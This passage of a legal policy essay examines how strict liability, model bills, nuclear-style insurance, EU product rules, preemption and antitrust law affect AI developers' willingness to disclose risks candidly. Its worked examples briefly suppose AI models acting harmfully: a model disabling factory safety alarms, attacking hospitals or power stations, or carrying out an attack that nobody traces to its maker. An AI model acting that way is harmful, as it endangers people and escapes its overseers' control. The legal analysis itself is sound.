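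The best argument for the internal reporting channel is that directors who learn about a fault have a strong reason to fix it. But the company has a reason to put lawyers in charge of the channel, because it can then claim attorney–client privilege over the investigation. LawAI warns that employees may not trust a channel run by lawyers who owe loyalty to the company. An engineer who distrusts it might go to the attorney general instead, or say nothing.

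## Strict liability for catastrophic harm

Whistleblower law protects an engineer who reports a broken safeguard, but victims can still use her report to prove that the company was careless. Under strict liability they would not need to prove this, because the company would have to pay for the harm even if it had been careful. Supporters of strict liability for catastrophic AI harm mostly want to compensate victims and make developers more cautious. The rule could also make candor safer, since a developer that must pay regardless of what it knew about a risk has less reason to hide that knowledge.

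### Why a warning costs less

In the earlier example of a $10 billion disaster, a frank document raised the victims' chance of winning a negligence suit from 50% to 70%, which added $2 billion to the developer's expected damages. Under strict liability, the victims might win 80% of the time with or without the document, so it would not add to the expected damages.

The developer is still worse off overall, because its expected damages are now $8 billion. No company would volunteer for strict liability to make it safer to speak candidly, so a court or legislature would have to impose it.

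A warning can even save the developer money. Polinsky and Shavell consider products that customers can use more or less safely, such as a drug that causes fewer side effects when taken with food. Under strict liability, the company has a reason to reveal bad news about such a product, because it pays for injuries that a warning could have helped customers avoid.

The same reasoning can apply to warning outsiders. If a developer expects to owe $400 million for its model's attacks on power stations, a warning that leads the stations' operators to install backup controls and halve the damage saves the developer $200 million. Under negligence, the warning might also prevent harm, but victims could use it to prove what the developer foresaw. The saving is smaller for dangers that outsiders can do little about, such as a new pathogen.

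### Whether developers look for danger

A company can be candid only about dangers it has found. Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), which covers product risks and accidents more generally, examines when liability gives people a reason to look for them. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014), Shavell found that strict liability leads people to learn as much as is good for society and then to take the right amount of care. Whether they do so under negligence depends on whether courts also penalize a failure to learn.

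An example with invented figures shows why. A developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a dangerous flaw. If the flaw exists, releasing the model without a safeguard would cause $2 billion in expected harm. The safeguard costs $300 million and would prevent all of that harm. A $5 million test would show whether the flaw exists.

Without the test, the expected harm is 0.10 × $2 billion, or $200 million. That is less than the safeguard's $300 million cost, so a developer that knows only this can reasonably leave the safeguard out. With the test, the developer buys the safeguard only if it finds the flaw, and its expected cost is $5 million + (0.10 × $300 million), or $35 million.

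| Liability rule | Developer's expected cost if it doesn't test | If it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $200 million | $35 million |
| Negligence, considering only what the developer knew | $0 | $35 million |
| Negligence, including a careless failure to test | $200 million | $35 million |

Testing saves society $165 million. Under strict liability the developer keeps that saving, so it runs the test. If courts consider only what the developer knew, it does better by not testing.

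Courts can correct this by asking what a company "should have known" and treating the failure to test as careless. But the victims then have to prove that the test existed and was worth running. The best evidence might be an email in which an engineer proposed the test and a manager refused, so the developer has a reason to discourage such emails. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that the test was worthwhile.

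Shavell's result assumes that the injurer has no insurance, and the example also assumes that it can pay the full damages. Neither assumption fits an AI catastrophe well.

### When an activity counts as abnormally dangerous

American courts already apply strict liability to some activities, such as blasting. Weil's summary of his own research, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, quotes the modern test, which requires that the activity be uncommon and create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Weil thinks courts could apply this test to the training and release of AI systems that nobody can reliably predict or control.

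A company's candid warnings can help victims meet the test for strict liability. Suppose an executive says, "Even a careful lab could lose control of a model like this, and nobody knows how to rule that out." In a negligence case, the statement would hurt the company only moderately, since it suggests that care might not have prevented the disaster. But it is close to a definition of an abnormally dangerous activity, so it could help victims argue for strict liability.

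A developer could reply that strict liability is unnecessary because reasonable care is enough to prevent accidents. In *Indiana Harbor Belt* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a chemical company whose toxic cargo had leaked from a railroad car, because ordinary care could have prevented the leak. But an AI developer that makes this argument after an accident invites the question of why it had not taken enough care. A developer's statement that it could have fixed a problem therefore supports a negligence claim, while a statement that nobody could have fixed it supports strict liability.

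Judges might also disagree about whether the activity is uncommon. A huge number of people use chatbots, but very few companies train frontier models.

Weil explains in AXRP's *28 – Suing Labs for AI Risk* (2024), a podcast interview, that the judge decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, while the jury decides most questions about negligence. Once one judge has classified frontier AI as abnormally dangerous, other courts may follow. An executive's warning could then expose competitors to strict liability too, which gives the whole industry a reason to disapprove of frank executives.

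Warnings can also influence legislators. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) argues for making AI companies share liability, and it begins with experts' estimates of extinction risk, including Amodei's range of 10% to 25%. A company lawyer worried about new laws could object to an executive giving such an estimate in an interview, even if no court would ever admit the interview as evidence.

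### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

A legislature can classify an activity as abnormally dangerous in advance. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a bill for states to copy, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity, so victims would not need an executive's warning to persuade a judge that it is.

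The bill applies to companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations in a training run and control a model capable of causing a catastrophe. The harm must involve at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries can come from a single event or add up over 12 months across all of a developer's models.

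Its main rules are as follows:

- A developer owes compensation "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent." It cannot defend itself by showing that the model acted on its own or contrary to its design.
- If several frontier developers contributed to the model, victims can collect the full amount from any of them. That developer can then recover part of it from the others, according to how much each contributed to causing the harm.
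- A company that releases a model's weights for others to use is liable for five years, but only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm.
- Ordinary users, cloud providers, universities and businesses that build on someone else's model owe nothing under the act, and developers can't use contracts to pass their liability on to others.
- Victims have six years to sue after they discover the injury, or should have discovered it. The state attorney general can also seek court orders and civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit for harm to critical infrastructure.
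- Victims keep every claim they have under existing law, including negligence and fraud.

The Future of Life Institute argues for the bill mainly on the ground that carelessness is hard to prove. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that "victims can't prove what they can't see," because the evidence is inside the developers' own labs. This argument also bears on candor, because a company gains less by never creating such evidence if victims can win without it.

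The bill protects candor less than its main rule suggests. Its open-weight provision brings back foreseeability, so a report warning how criminals might adapt a released model would help prove the developer liable for the resulting harm. Victims could also add a negligence claim, cite the developer's warnings as support, and seek punitive damages. The bill does not limit those damages or keep any document out of evidence.

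The high thresholds also create a problem because a developer writes most of its safety records before it knows how large an accident will be. An engineer who notes that a filter is weak cannot know whether the result will be 3 deaths or 300. If it is 3, any lawsuit would fall under existing law, where her note could help prove negligence. Since small accidents are much more common than catastrophes, a lawyer would probably still advise against writing such notes. A lower threshold would protect more of these notes, but it would also make developers pay for many more accidents.

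### Rhode Island's narrower version

A 2025 Rhode Island bill, *H 5224*, would have made developers of large models strictly liable for injuries to people who were not using the model, "regardless of the degree of care they exercised." It would have applied even when the harm was not catastrophic. Weil supported the bill.

According to a summary from the Rhode Island General Assembly, a developer would not have been liable if the user had caused the harm intentionally or negligently, or if the developer showed that the system had met the standard of care for a human doing the same task.

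Comparing an AI system with a human is good for candor because the test depends on what the system did rather than what its maker knew. If an AI agent managing a chemical plant opened the wrong valve, the court would ask whether a careful human operator would have opened it. An engineer's earlier memo expressing worry about the agent would have little bearing on that question.

The exception for users does less to encourage candor. A terrorist who uses a model to build a weapon intends the harm, so the victims would have had to sue the developer for negligence, and the developer's warnings would still have mattered. The bill would therefore have encouraged candor about models that act alone more than about misuse.

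A Senate committee set aside the companion bill for further study in March 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025). Legislators tried again in 2026 with H 8052. The bill tracker LegiPlex (2026) reports that the new bill would let courts presume a developer's state of mind in some circumstances unless the developer proved otherwise. Victims would then depend less on frank documents, and a developer would have a reason to keep records showing its good intentions.

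Gilrein (2026) opposed H 8052 on behalf of TechNet, a technology trade group. He argued that the bill would make Rhode Island a national outlier, and that the law usually reserves strict liability for inherently dangerous activities, not general-purpose technology. Victims' lawyers would answer the second argument by quoting the industry's own statements about extinction, which gives a trade group another reason to want its members to make fewer of them.

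### The nuclear precedent

Congress dealt with a similar problem in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, when private companies were reluctant to build nuclear power stations because one accident could ruin them. Each operator must now buy $500 million of private insurance for its site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute up to a fixed amount for each reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Operators are not liable beyond that total, although Congress has promised to consider further help for victims.

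Operators also give up most of their defenses if federal regulators declare a serious accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence." They cannot then argue that they took reasonable care, so victims do not have to find out what the company knew. But regulators decided that Three Mile Island did not qualify, so an operator that writes down a fault can't be sure that a court won't consider whether it was careful. The Future of Life Institute's thresholds have the same problem.

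*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement for AI. The developer would be strictly liable up to a cap, nobody else would be liable, and the developer would have to carry insurance. Trout suggests that raising the cap much beyond $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. A cap also limits how much a developer can lose because of a frank document, and exclusive liability keeps companies from using each other's safety reports to shift the blame.

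Nuclear operators are often candid with one another. Their shared liability gives each of them a reason to want honest reports about the others. Trout describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares what it learns. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

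It is hard to tell how much of this candor comes from the liability rules. Trout also credits peer pressure, the industry's dependence on public trust and the constant threat of tougher regulation. AI developers compete for customers much more directly than regional power companies do, so they may be less willing to show one another their faults.

A defendant's knowledge could also matter under the nuclear regime, because it could support punitive damages. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal nuclear law did not bar punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination. Congress later barred such damages where the federal government would have to pay them. An AI law meant to protect candor would need to address punitive damages from the start.

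### Stronger reasons to dispute causation

Under strict liability, victims still have to prove that the developer's model caused their injuries. This would be easy if the model's logs showed it shutting down a hospital's computers. It would be much harder if a terrorist had used advice from the model that he might have found elsewhere.

A safety report can supply the missing proof. In the earlier example of a frank report, with a model's help, 30% of untrained volunteers could plan a dangerous step in making a pathogen, compared with 5% without it. So about 25 of every 30 people who succeeded with the model would have failed without it. If the terrorist was like those volunteers, the model probably made the difference, and a civil case requires no more than that. The developer would argue that the terrorist was more skilled than the volunteers.

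Such a report could cost the developer more under strict liability than under negligence. Suppose victims of a $10 billion disaster have a 50% chance of proving carelessness and an independent 60% chance of proving causation. They must prove both under negligence but only causation under strict liability. The table shows how much three documents would add to the developer's expected damages, excluding punitive damages.

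| What the document shows | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| A manager skipped a known safeguard, which raises the chance of proving carelessness to 70% | $1.2 billion | $0 |
| The model gives novices dangerous help, which raises the chance of proving causation to 80% | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| The model carried out an attack that nobody had traced to the developer | $5 billion | $10 billion |

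Under strict liability, an engineer can criticize her managers' decisions more safely, but the company has more to lose when she records what the model can do. This is a serious drawback because regulators and other developers probably learn more from test results than from an account of who skipped a safeguard.

An attack that only the developer knows its model caused is even more worrying, because an honest incident report would make a lawsuit nearly certain when there would otherwise be no one to sue. Strict liability doubles the damages the developer can expect from reporting. A legislature that adopts it would therefore also need to require incident reports, impose large penalties for hiding incidents, and prevent developers from quietly deleting logs.

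The Future of Life Institute's bill requires victims to prove causation. Legislators could instead have courts presume causation when a model gave detailed help with the relevant weapon, unless the developer proves that the help made no difference. The developer would then have less to gain from leaving its test results vague and might run more tests in the hope of finding evidence in its favor.

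### Charging for disasters that nobody could pay for

Courts cannot collect damages after human extinction, and no company could pay for the deaths of a million people. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes that after a smaller, related accident, the developer should compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages for the risk of such a catastrophe.

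In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he gives a formula for the punitive damages in each case:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

*N* is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. *CP* is this plaintiff's compensation, and *CT* is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected before release. The last fraction measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is related to the risk of catastrophe, compared with the average injury. If precautions that halve expected injuries of the plaintiff's kind also halve the risk of catastrophe, *EP* is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, *EP* is 0.2.

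Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss is

N = $10 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $1 billion.

Now suppose there is also a 10% chance of a smaller accident that would do $500 million in damage, and that this is the only kind of compensable harm the model could cause. *CT* is 10% of $500 million, or $50 million, so *CP* divided by *CT* is 10. The last fraction is 1, because there is only one kind of injury. If the accident happens, the punitive damages are

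S = $1 billion × 10 × 1 = $10 billion.

The developer has a 10% chance of paying $10 billion, so its expected payment is $1 billion, which equals the risk it created. The result depends on measuring *CT* before the release. At one point Weil suggests estimating it from the harm the system has actually done. In this example, that would make *CP* and *CT* equal, reduce the award to $1 billion and leave the developer paying for only a tenth of the risk.

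The award depends heavily on what the company knew about the risk. Suppose its chief executive had told an interviewer that the chance of the $10 trillion disaster was 1 in 1,000. If the jury adopts that figure, *N* becomes $10 billion and the punitive damages become $100 billion. The interview costs the company $90 billion if the smaller accident happens, or $9 billion in expectation. A competitor with an equally dangerous model, whose chief executive had given no such estimate, would pay $10 billion for the same accident.

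Weil would also drop the requirement of malice or recklessness for punitive damages. Even a careful company would then have to pay them, and the executive's estimate would help determine the amount.

Weil's definition of *N* offers some protection, because the jury would look for the estimate a reasonable person would have made with the information the company had or should have had. An executive's unsupported guess should therefore count for little. In the AXRP interview, Weil adds that the relevant probability concerns the particular system, not AI as a whole, so Amodei's range for the whole technology would not be the right figure for one model.

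Still, Weil expects the parties' experts to disagree and thinks juries could choose any estimate in the reasonable range. If that range ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 1,000, the award could be anywhere from $5 billion to $100 billion. Jurors looking for a reason to choose one end might well settle on the number the defendant's own chief executive had used.

Weil is not very worried about imprecise juries, because random errors cancel out if companies' expected payments roughly match their risks. But if juries rely on companies' own estimates, the errors will not be random, because frank companies will consistently pay more than quiet ones that took the same risk.

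The proposal could also make companies hide small accidents. In the example, a company that reported a $500 million accident nobody had connected with it would expose itself to another $10 billion in punitive damages. Weil acknowledges a related problem in a reply below the summary of his research: companies might try to eliminate small warning accidents without doing much about the catastrophe. He would therefore give the last fraction in the formula a lot of weight. This would reward companies for reducing the risk of catastrophe but would not stop them from concealing an accident.

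Constitutional limits may prevent any of this. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be acceptable, and the awards in the example are 20 and 200 times the compensation. In a 1993 case the Court considered the harm that a defendant's scheme might have caused, which helps Weil, but he concedes that there is no precedent for calculating damages from risks that never came true. Legislators could abolish the malice requirement, but they couldn't remove the constitutional limits by statute.

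### Whether independent estimates would help

Weil suggests that outside evaluators such as METR could estimate *N*. For each route to a catastrophe, they would estimate the chance that the model was capable of following it and the chance that a capable model would do so. If these were 2% and 0.5%, the chance of a catastrophe by that route would be 0.02 × 0.005, or 1 in 10,000. Adding up the chances for the known routes would give a minimum, since the evaluators might have missed some routes.

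These estimates would not remove the penalty on candor if courts treated them as ordinary testimony. The victims' lawyer would ask the evaluator why her figure was a tenth of the chief executive's, and the jury could choose either figure.

A statute could go further and require the jury to use an estimate that independent evaluators completed before the model's release. The executive could then say "1 in 1,000" on a podcast, or argue publicly that the evaluators were wrong, without changing the size of the award.

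However, evaluators rely on what the company tells them. Suppose an engineer reveals a flaw that raises the evaluators' estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. The award after the smaller accident rises by $10 billion, and the company's expected cost rises by $1 billion. Weil wants companies to face that cost, since it gives them a reason to fix the flaw. But a company could also avoid the cost by keeping the engineer away from the evaluators.

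Independent estimates would therefore make leaders' public statements safer but put more pressure on confidential reports and internal documents. Evaluators would need direct access to the model, logs and staff, and a fee that did not depend on the company's goodwill. A statute could also require the jury to use the highest reasonable estimate if the developer had hidden something important from the evaluators. Concealment would then cost the developer more than disclosure, at least if it expected someone to find out.

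### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union has a milder kind of strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member countries must put into national law by December 9, 2026, expressly covers software. Victims must prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires.

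Candid documents matter at several points in a case. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence while protecting its trade secrets, and if the company refuses, they presume that the product was defective. They also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

A presumption also applies to very complex products. If proving the case would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link was likely, and the company must then disprove it. This would probably help many people injured by AI. It also reduces what a company gains by keeping vague records, because the lack of a clear explanation can count against the company.

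The company can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. The test is objective, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance. In a 1997 case about the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice said the test covers the most advanced knowledge available, as long as it was accessible. Countries may remove this defense for some products.

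Suppose a developer reports in 2027 that its model sometimes disables safety alarms when it controls industrial equipment. A year later the model does this at a factory, and an explosion kills people living nearby. The developer can hardly defend itself by claiming that nobody could have discovered the fault. Competitors whose models have the same fault may also lose that defense, because they could have read the report. A company therefore gains little from not looking for a fault if others have published it.

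A warning does not excuse the developer, since describing a defect does not make a product safe. But a published warning may lead the factory to keep a human in charge of the alarms, which would leave the developer with fewer victims to compensate.

The directive would cover only part of the loss from a catastrophe. It compensates individuals for death, injury, and damage to private property and data. A power company could not use it to recover the cost of a wrecked station, nor could a government recover the cost of an emergency.

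The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over careless conduct. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. Because the directive dealt with fault, it would have made records of what a company knew more useful to victims. The EU abandoned the proposal in early 2025, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025). Without it, EU victims whose losses fall outside the product rules must rely on national law.

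### Damages beyond any company's assets

Strict liability has less effect on a company that cannot pay. Friedman notes that Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion in damage and that one estimate of COVID-19's cost to the United States is $16 trillion. A company with $100 billion would lose the same $100 billion in a $200 billion disaster as in a $10 trillion one. It therefore has too little reason to look for the larger danger, despite Shavell's result.

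Insurance alone would not close the gap. Weil said in 2024 that liability policies tended to cover at most around $10 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses about $20 billion as an amount that insurers could feasibly cover mostly or fully. Some developers can now pay more than that themselves, since Anthropic alone raised about $81 billion from its share offering. But some of that money will already have been spent on computers by the time of any disaster, and new investors would be hard to find afterwards.

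Even so, Weil and Trout want to make insurance compulsory, because an insurer is likely to be more cautious than a developer that underestimates the danger. Weil suggests that a regulator could decide how much coverage each model needs and allow its release only if the developer can buy that much. Weil and Arnold point out that this works only if the developer would otherwise be liable, because an insurer has no reason to price a risk its customer would never have to pay for.

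An insurer needs candid information to set the premium, and it can send engineers to check, as nuclear insurers do. A company that hides a known fault also risks losing its coverage. But honesty can be expensive. Suppose an insurer charges $20 million to cover a model that nobody has tested for a certain danger. If a test finds nothing, the premium falls to $15 million, and if it finds the danger, the premium rises to $65 million. With a 10% chance of bad news, the average is still

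(0.90 × $15 million) + (0.10 × $65 million) = $20 million.

A company that dislikes uncertainty would rather pay the $20 million than take that gamble. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this "classification risk" and show that it can make a company prefer not to learn about a danger, even under strict liability. The test is still worthwhile if it lets the company prevent enough harm. An insurer could also refuse to cover an untested model, or fix the premium before the test and offer a discount for repairing whatever the test finds.

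If a company with compulsory insurance lies to its insurer, the insurer could cancel the policy and leave the victims unpaid. A better rule would make the insurer pay the victims and then let it recover the money from the company.

Friedman proposes that if the company responsible can't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers cover the rest. They would then have a reason to monitor one another, share safety tools and press for honest reports, as nuclear operators do. Friedman also suggests an exemption from antitrust law for their agreements about safety.

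Each developer's share would depend on the risk it posed, which Friedman would estimate from figures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. None of these figures rises when a company admits a fault. A formula based on published test results would probably measure danger more accurately, but developers would then pay more if they published bad results.

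## Claims that a state safe harbor cannot block

Most of the reforms described so far would be state laws, but opponents can use a company's warning against it in courts outside the state that passed the law. A developer in San Francisco might publish a test result that a California evidence rule protects and still face a lawsuit in Texas, a federal antitrust claim or a regulator in Brussels. Its lawyers have to plan for the least protective jurisdiction, so one state's rule may do little to make the company more candid.

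### How far one state's protection reaches

Suppose California enacts the model clause, which stops victims from using a developer's labeled safety disclosure to prove negligence and exempts confidential disclosures from discovery. The developer's AI system then attacks hospitals in several states, and patients die.

| Where the families sue | Confidential report | Published report |
|---|---|---|
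| California state court | Protected | Protected |
| Federal court, negligence claim under California law | Probably protected | Uncertain |
| Federal court, claim under federal law | Probably not protected | Not protected |
| Texas state court | Up to the Texas judge | Probably not protected |
| Foreign court | Depends on that country's law | Probably not protected |

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 501, federal judges apply state privilege law to state-law claims, such as negligence, and federal privilege law to federal claims. A federal judge hearing a California negligence claim would therefore probably let the developer withhold its confidential report.

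The published report is less secure in federal court, because a rule that only keeps a document from the jury is not a privilege. Federal Rule 402 admits relevant evidence unless the Constitution, a federal statute or another federal rule excludes it, and it makes no exception for state statutes. Some federal judges have still followed state exclusion rules, treating them as part of the state's injury law, while others have refused. California could make federal courts more likely to exclude the report by writing the clause as a change to negligence law itself, which they have to apply.

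A plaintiff who adds a federal claim can defeat even a true state privilege. In *Agster v. Maricopa County* (2005), the parents of a man who died in an Arizona jail sued under both federal civil rights law and state law, and sought the county's internal review of his death. Arizona law made the review privileged. A federal appeals court applied federal privilege law to the whole case, found that federal law had no such privilege, and let the parents have the review.

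Federal judges can recognize new privileges. The Supreme Court did so for psychotherapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), partly because all 50 states already had a similar rule. A privilege for AI developers that only California had adopted would carry little weight with federal judges, but one that most states had adopted might persuade them.

A Texas state judge would start with Texas law. The *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, an influential summary, favors admitting evidence that is privileged elsewhere but not in the state where the trial takes place, unless there is a special reason to exclude it. A confidential promise that the developer relied on might be such a reason, but a special reason is harder to find for a report that anyone can download.

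Courts in other states may also decline to honor a state's grant of immunity from lawsuits. In *Pacific Employers* (1939), California awarded compensation to a Massachusetts company's employee who had been hurt while working in California, although Massachusetts law purported to limit such workers to its own compensation scheme. The Supreme Court let the award stand. On that reasoning, California's courts could have refused to honor the immunity in Illinois's SB 3444 when the victims were Californians.

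Foreign courts and regulators apply their own rules, and American judges can help them get documents. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), AMD wanted documents in the United States to support its complaint about Intel to the European Commission. The Supreme Court held that federal judges may order a company to produce evidence for such a proceeding. The statute that authorizes these orders does not let judges override a "legally applicable privilege," but whether a California rule would count as one is uncertain.

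### What Congress could do, and where preemption stands

A federal statute could protect a disclosure in every American court, as the road-survey privilege in *Pierce County v. Guillen* did. Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act takes this approach for reports to the Commerce Department. Congress could also extend the protection to federal claims, which no state can do, but the statute could not bind foreign courts.

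Much of the federal debate has instead been about overriding state AI laws. Federal law preempts, or displaces, state law that conflicts with it. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a theory that federal law already displaces some state AI laws.

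None of this is a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado rewrote its AI act before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. SB 53 was therefore still enforceable in early December 2026, as were the older state laws that victims and attorneys general rely on.

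The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which went to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets.

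The bill would change what developers must report but do little to reduce the legal risk of writing those reports. It preserves generally applicable state law, so families could still sue for negligence and use the federal reports as evidence. A state could probably keep its own evidence rule, because the rule imposes no obligation on developers, but it would have to cover reports filed with the federal government to protect them.

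The U.S. House bill also covers fewer misleading statements than SB 53. In the transparency reports that developers publish with new models, it bans only knowing falsehoods. It separately penalizes false information in a large developer's registration with the government, and material misrepresentations or omissions in the reports that the largest developers must file after an outside assessment. None of these rules covers interviews. If the bill displaced California's broader ban, an executive who misled the public on a podcast would break neither law, though she might still commit fraud.

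Under the bill, licensed organizations that assess the largest developers could not be sued over a catastrophe unless their willful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. That removes a reason for an assessor to soften its conclusions. But the immunity does not cover the developer, and victims could still use the assessor's report in a suit against the developer.

Democrats take over the House in January, and the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, now wants "floor preemption," which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. A state evidence rule would be hard to classify under that test, because developers would call it protective for encouraging warnings and victims would say it protects only developers.

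### The lawsuit over a slowdown

A federal antitrust claim can matter even before anyone is hurt. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly and that this made subscriptions less valuable.

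The subscribers' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed his proposals the same day. The subscribers treat the essay as the offer and the endorsements as acceptance.

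Amodei had also written that the government should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The subscribers cite the request as proof that the companies knew they might be breaking the law, and Altman's reply as proof that they went ahead regardless. Candor about a legal risk therefore gave the subscribers more evidence, as candor about a technical risk can for plaintiffs in a negligence suit.

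The case has obvious weaknesses. The subscribers must show a commitment among the companies, and agreeing with an essay does not commit a company to its recommendations. They must also show that the commitment harmed them. But a public proposal can be enough to lead to an FTC action. In 2004 an executive at Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts, used a call with investors to describe how the company and its main rival could end a price war. The FTC accused Valassis of inviting its rival to collude, and the company settled in 2006.

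The subscribers do not dispute that the executives' fears are sincere, but sincerity would be a weak defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument, because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is good and does not let competitors decide otherwise among themselves. An argument that racing is too dangerous sounds very much like the engineers' defense. The AI companies could still argue that a particular safety arrangement improves their products or makes competition work better.

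The statements that create antitrust risk are often different from those that create negligence risk.

| What an executive says | In a negligence suit | In an antitrust suit |
|---|---|---|
| "Our next model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster" | Evidence that the company knew | Little use alone |
| "We are delaying it by three months" | Evidence of care | Lawful if the company decided alone |
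| "We will delay if our rivals do" | Invites the question of why it didn't delay anyway | Possible offer to collude |
| "Congress should make all of us delay" | Evidence that the company knew | Protected as a request to government |

Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself. But a leader who believes that slowing down alone would only let a less careful rival get ahead cannot fully explain that belief without talking about what the rivals should do.

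The possible damages are far larger than SB 53's fines. Suppose a slowdown cost 50 million subscribers $1 a month each for six months. They would lose $300 million, which the Sherman Act's triple damages would raise to $900 million. The subscribers could collect the whole amount from one company, which would have no right under federal antitrust law to make the other companies contribute.

California could not block a federal antitrust claim with an evidence rule, because the claim arises under federal law. The state could instead replace competition with regulation under state-action immunity. The Supreme Court extends that immunity to private companies only if the state clearly states a policy of displacing competition and actively supervises the companies' conduct. California would have to review the terms of any agreement to slow development and have the power to reject them. A statute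 that only allowed developers to agree among themselves would fail that test.

### Asking the government to act

The *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine protects competitors from antitrust liability when they jointly ask the government for something, even if it would hurt their rivals or customers. Its name comes from two Supreme Court cases, one about railroads that campaigned for laws against truckers (1961) and one about a union and large coal companies that lobbied for higher wages at their smaller competitors' expense (1965). Under it, the four AI companies could hold a joint press conference and urge Congress to limit how fast anyone may train new models. The subscribers seem to accept this. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or agencies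 for regulation.

However, the doctrine does not cover a private agreement to do what the government has not yet required. In *Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., stopped taking new cases until the city raised their pay. The city passed the legislation they wanted, but the Supreme Court still treated the boycott as an illegal restraint of trade. Developers that agreed to pause until Congress acted would be in a similar position.

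It also does not protect "sham" petitions, such as a baseless lawsuit that a company files only to burden a competitor. A sincere request for AI regulation would not be a sham, even if the company also hoped to profit from it.

The doctrine also gives candor only limited protection, because it limits what companies can be liable for but does not automatically exclude their statements from evidence. In the 1965 case, the Court noted that a judge may still admit evidence of lobbying to show the purpose and character of other conduct. The chatbot subscribers use a July 2026 statement by AI employees for this purpose. The signers asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, which is petitioning, but they also described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The subscribers cite that as an early sign of coordination.

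### A waiver or official guidance

Congress could exempt safety talks from antitrust law. In the 1998 law on the year 2000 computer bug, it temporarily exempted companies that cooperated to prevent failures, but not those that fixed prices or output, divided markets or organized boycotts. The same exemption for AI developers would let them share test results and repairs. It would not clearly cover an agreement to release fewer or weaker models, which looks like a limit on output.

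Most antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. Another thought guidance was easier to revise than a statute as the technology changed. A third wanted frontier AI to be regulated in advance, which would reduce the need for a private agreement.

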